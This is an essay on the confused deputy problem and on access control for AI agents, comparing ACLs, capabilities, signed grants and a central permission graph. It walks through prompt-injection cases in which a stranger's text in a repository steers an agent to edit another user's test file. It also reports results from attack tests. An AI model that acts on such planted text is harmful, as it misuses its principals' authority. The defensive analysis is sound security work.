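*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its home folder, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that folder. The same folder held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. One customer gave that name for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

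The customer had no right to change BILL, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy found no good way to fix this in the compiler. Refusing to write to any file in SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, while refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files in the folder exposed. The system's rule for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

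In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to express which one it meant to use. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between them. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's authority, which would fail if the customer had named BILL. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

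In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes it another for the debugging output. A customer who has no capability for BILL therefore can't make the compiler write debugging output to it.

### An agent with two grants

Suppose Ben hires Ana's repair agent to update the documentation in his own repository on the same morning. His grant covers only that documentation. A stranger has added an instruction to one of Ben's documents for AI tools to change the expected total in Ana's `test_invoice.py`.

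The ACL for Ana's test file includes "repair agent: write". The code host identifies the agent correctly, finds it on the list and allows the edit. Nothing in the request shows that it came from Ben's job. A separate entry for each job would help, but ACL systems usually list whole user accounts, as Miller and colleagues observed, because someone has to keep the lists up to date.

With capabilities, the result depends on which ones are within reach. If the operator starts a separate process for Ben's job and gives it only a capability for his documents, the stranger's text supplies a file name but no capability, and the edit is impossible. If one process holds both capabilities, the text may persuade the model to use Ana's. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) points out that capabilities fix the problem for a single call, as in Hardy's story, but that a program working through many steps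 may hold several unrelated permissions at once. It therefore ties each action to the request that started it. If C₀ is the set of permissions behind that request, every later set C must satisfy

C ⊆ C₀.

Ben's request began with permission for his documents only, so nothing that follows from it may change Ana's tests, whatever else the agent holds.

A signed grant can have the same effect if every request must name the grant it relies on. The agent's software attaches Ben's grant to everything it does for Ben, so the code host refuses the edit to Ana's repository because Ben's grant doesn't cover it. This is Hardy's hat-switching, with one hat for each grant. It works only if an ordinary program chooses the grant, based on which job is running. If the model chooses, the stranger can include text telling it to name Ana's grant.

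### When the request stays inside the grant

Now suppose the stranger puts the same line in a comment in Ana's billing code. The agent reads it during Ana's job, and the software correctly attaches Ana's grant, which allows changes to `test_invoice.py`. An ACL or a capability would also allow the edit.

This is still a confused deputy attack under the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), because the stranger can't write to Ana's tests, but the agent can, and it acts on the stranger's text. The verifier can see from the named grant which permission the agent is using, but not whose words led to the action.

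Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved a general version of this limit. They designed a small programming language with two sets of rules, one that checked each write against an access policy and one that controlled which capabilities a program could obtain. The capability rules stopped the compiler attack, but not attacks in which the attacker designates the target only implicitly. For example, a program might hold capabilities for two files and choose which one to write to based on a number the user enters. The user can then pick the file without naming it or supplying a capability. Ana's agent is in a similar position when a comment influences which test it edits.

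Capabilities prevented every such attack only when the language was so restricted that it was useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where values came from gave the same guarantee with fewer restrictions, which supports AgentCap's decision to check the origin of a payment's recipient.

Supporters of capabilities accept a similar limit. In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked a mailing list in July whether anyone had proved that capability systems exclude the attack. William Leslie replied that a program can always put its capabilities in a table and let a client choose one. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, said that the paper's argument applies to programs that designate things only by capability, and that many normal programs don't. AI agents rarely do, because they find file names in text and pass them to their tools. Surapani and colleagues therefore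 go too far when they write that the confused deputy "cannot arise" under a strict capability discipline.

### Access to a tool is not a capability

Agent developers often use "capability" in a weaker sense, for a tool the agent may call, as in Mellafe Zuvic's title *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. A capability in Hardy's sense would identify both the account and the right to pay it. With a payment tool, the model supplies the account number, so a toolkit that restricts only which tools the agent may call separates the permission from its target, as Tymshare did.

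Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, checks the values in each call. It refuses tools that aren't in its policy, protected values that aren't on an approved list, amounts outside a set range, and calls that lack a required identifier for detecting repeats. It also refuses a call if the check itself fails. In tests, it blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and had 40 rounds. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test.

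These small tests exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount. Checking whether that value exceeds a limit always returns false, so the payment passed. ScopeGate now requires a finite number within the allowed range.

The need for such a check varies with the model. In a separate comparison of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action in 60.3% of cases on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. An operator who uses a cheaper model therefore relies more on the program around it.

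Mellafe Zuvic also requires that no model output influence the approved values, even indirectly or while someone is preparing the policy. Ana can meet this requirement for file paths, but not for the text the agent writes in the tests.

### Three objections to capabilities

In 2003, Miller and colleagues argued against three common beliefs: that ACLs and capabilities are equivalent, that capability systems can't confine a program, and that nobody can revoke a capability.

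Their case against equivalence went beyond the point that the access matrix omits the rules for changing it. An ACL system separates a file's name from the permission to use it, and Tymshare's customer exploited that separation. Someone with control over a file can also edit its whole ACL, whereas each holder of capabilities manages its own. Rajani and colleagues later confirmed formally that every program that runs under their capability rules also runs under their access-control rules, but not the reverse. For example, their access-control rules let a program store a reference to a file it may not change, while their capability rules prevent it from obtaining that reference.

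The belief about confinement goes back to an attack that Boebert described in 1984. It involves two programs, one with low security clearance and one with high. The high-clearance program may read the other's file but must not write to it, because that could leak secrets.

1. The low-clearance program holds a capability to write to its own file. It saves a copy of that capability in the file.
2. The high-clearance program reads the file and obtains the capability.
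3. It uses the capability to write secrets into the file, where the low-clearance program can read them.

Miller and colleagues replied that the attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so the second program could read the file's text but couldn't get a working capability from it. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) adds that Boebert's system checked clearances when it first handed out capabilities, but failed later as the capabilities spread.

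This reply doesn't work for signed grants, because a signed grant is data. Ana's agent could paste one into a test file or a message. Anyone who read it there could use it directly if it were a bearer token, or ask the agent to act under it if it named the agent's key. Miller and colleagues class SPKI certificates as "capabilities as keys", which a holder can copy and give to anyone. They concede that the objections about confinement and revocation are both true of that model.

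Revocation in a capability system needs a running program between the agent and the file, because nobody can take a capability back from a program that holds it. Ana can give the agent a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file, and keep the power to turn the forwarder off. Once she turns it off, the agent still holds its capability but can't use it to reach the file. Any helper that received the capability from the agent loses access too. Redell described this method in 1974.

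### What lists do better

If Ana finds customer records in `tests/billing`, she will want to know at once who can read them. An ACL lists those users in one place. Capabilities are spread among the programs that hold them, and copies of signed grants may be anywhere. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that administrators find lists appealing because they can enumerate users they know, such as people.

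Access-control lists also give the system more control over how permission spreads. Wallach and colleagues, quoted by Miller and colleagues, argued that the system should mediate when one program passes a privilege to another. Otherwise, everyone has to trust each program that receives a capability to protect it. Miller and colleagues answered that two programs can share a capability only if they can communicate, and that a system can block that communication. This answer is good for an isolated process but weak for an agent whose job is to exchange messages with other agents and outside services.

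Subramanian and Sengupta still prefer capability tokens for agents, because operators may create many short-lived agents, and lists scale poorly when the agents keep changing. A signed grant can reduce the work of updating the list. The list can name Ana, whose rights rarely change, and her grant can link a temporary agent to her.

Both older approaches need extra records for auditing. A list shows who has access now, but not who approved it, and a bare capability doesn't include a record of its history. According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), a capability design named Horton addressed the question of who authorized an action. A signed grant provides part of this information.

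| Question | Access-control list | Capability | Signed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can touch this file? | Read the file's list | Search the capabilities of every program | Search every grant, if someone kept a register |
| What can this agent touch? | Search the list of every file | Read the agent's capabilities | Read its grants, then add any access it has by other means |
| How does permission pass on? | Someone with control over the list adds a name | The holder sends it to a program it can reach | The holder signs a narrower grant or hands over a bearer token |
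| How fast can the owner withdraw it? | At the next check | At the next use, if the owner kept a forwarder's switch | At expiry, unless the verifier looks for cancellations |
| Do checks work offline? | Yes, with a local copy of the list, which may be out of date | Yes, within one computer | Yes, but they miss cancellations |
| What can an auditor prove? | Who had access, if the system logged changes to the list | Little, without a separate log | That the holder of the owner's key signed these terms |

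### Canceling a three-hour grant at 10:30

Suppose the agent sends 20 requests a minute, and Ana cancels her grant halfway through its three hours. How long the agent keeps its access depends on how the verifier checks:

| How the verifier checks | Access ends | Requests after 10:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the current list for every request | 10:30, plus a short network delay | Almost none |
| Accepts a token for 50 requests, of which 30 remain | 10:31:30 | 30 |
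| Accepts five-minute tokens, the last one issued at 10:28 | 10:33 | 60 |
| Uses a copy of the revocation list from 10:10, valid for an hour | 11:10 | 800 |
| Checks only the signed grant, offline | 12:00 | 1,800 |

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compares each token to a cached copy of a permission, which may be out of date. If an agent makes v requests per minute and a token lasts T minutes, the agent can make up to v × T requests after the permission is cancelled. Limiting each token to n requests caps this number at n, however fast the agent works. In a simulation at 100 requests per time step, tokens that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 requests after cancellation, while tokens limited to 50 requests allowed 50. Sending a cancellation notice immediately still allowed 500, because the notice took five steps to arrive.

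A request limit doesn't set an end time. If the agent paused at 10:30, it could use its remaining 30 requests at 11:55, so the token also needs an expiry time. Even a low limit wouldn't protect a deployment key, because one request is enough to read it.

When helpers hold grants derived from Ana's, the verifier has to check that the original is still valid. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that it look up each parent grant in turn, which takes longer as the chain grows. The verifier could instead check a published cryptographic summary of the grants that are still valid, which avoids these lookups but requires more complex cryptography.

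Refusing new requests immediately may not stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent may have used its token to create another token or start a lasting job, or a service may have accepted an operation that it will finish without checking again. Suppose the agent asks the company's test server at 10:29 to run the billing tests every hour. The server uses its own credentials, so the runs continue after Ana cancels. The paper's protocol therefore treats revocation as complete only when it has evidence that every such token, job and operation has stopped, and marks the rest as open or unknown. Zhou and Zhang note that stopping a submitted request requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out.

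### Where a signed grant belongs

The same signed grant can work like a capability or like evidence for a list-based decision, depending on the verifier. Let G be the set of requests that the grant covers, W its time window, and P(t) the set that the current policy allows at time t. Once the signature has passed, one kind of verifier allows request r at time t if

r ∈ G and t ∈ W.

For a verifier that checks only the grant, presenting it is enough, as with a key. The other kind of verifier adds a third condition, r ∈ P(t), so its decision also depends on current access-control lists. Suppose Ana grants her agent access to the billing code until noon, but her employer bars agents from that code at 10:00. The first verifier lets the agent continue until noon, and the second refuses its next request. A verifier that looks up only cancellations would stop the agent if Ana cancelled the grant,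 but would not enforce her employer's change.

Even the first kind of grant isn't a full capability in Hardy's sense, because the name and the permission remain separate. The request contains a path such as `tests/billing/test_invoice.py`, and the verifier has to compare that text with the grant. Miller and colleagues noticed the same separation in SPKI. They also noticed that SPKI had no secure way to attach a certificate to a particular message, so a receiver couldn't be sure what the permission was for. Requiring every request to name its grant, under a fresh signature from the agent, solves the second problem.

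Ana's grant suits the second kind of verifier. Her code host stores the files and has to be online for the agent to reach them, so looking up the current policy adds little overhead. An offline check makes more sense for a test machine with no network connection, provided the grant expires soon after it is issued.

If the host accepts either a valid grant or an entry on the access-control list, an agent whose grant has expired can still get access through Ana's login. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Surapani and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining lists, capabilities and information-flow controls. The combination is safer if the host requires both the grant and the list to allow a request, although one outdated entry can then block legitimate work.

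### Permissions in a central graph

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, make the case for keeping changeable permissions in one place. They object that the contents of a token stay fixed after a server issues it, while an agent's situation keeps changing. Their system stores permissions as a graph of relationships, and a token's job is to supply facts for the graph. Ana's could include:

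```
ana        delegatee  repair-agent   (until 12:00)
session-1  actor      repair-agent
shop       holder     session-1
billing    in_scope   shop
billing    viewer     ana
```

The agent may read the billing folder only if a chain of delegations leads from a person who may read the folder to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organization, here `shop`. Ibrahim and Li prove that the system allows no agent access unless both conditions hold. If Ana deletes the first line at 10:30, the next check fails for the agent and for any helper whose access depended on it. The same happens if Ana loses her own access to the folder.

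The graph also lets Ana answer the first two questions in the comparison above (what the agent may access and which agents can read a file) without collecting tokens.

Ibrahim and Li tested the design on artificial data modeled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Adding agents raised the median check time by up to 32%, but the average more than doubled in the larger cases because some checks were much slower than the rest.

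However, everyone has to rely on a central service. The design assumes that agents can reach one trusted domain and that programs in front of each resource query it before every action. Anyone who can write to the graph can also create permissions, and a stored line such as `ana delegatee repair-agent` doesn't prove that Ana agreed to it. The service could require her signed grant before adding the line and keep the grant as evidence for auditors, while the graph would determine what is currently allowed.

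A central graph can also bring back Hardy's problem. The published check determines whether a given agent may view a given resource, but not which job the request belongs to. If the repair agent has open sessions for both Ana and Ben, the stranger's line in Ben's document could lead it to read Ana's billing code, and the graph would contain a valid chain from Ana. Ibrahim and Li's example limits this risk by using separate agents for reading documents and changing code, each with its own delegation. Ana and Ben could do the same with one agent identity per job, or the code host could include the session in every check.
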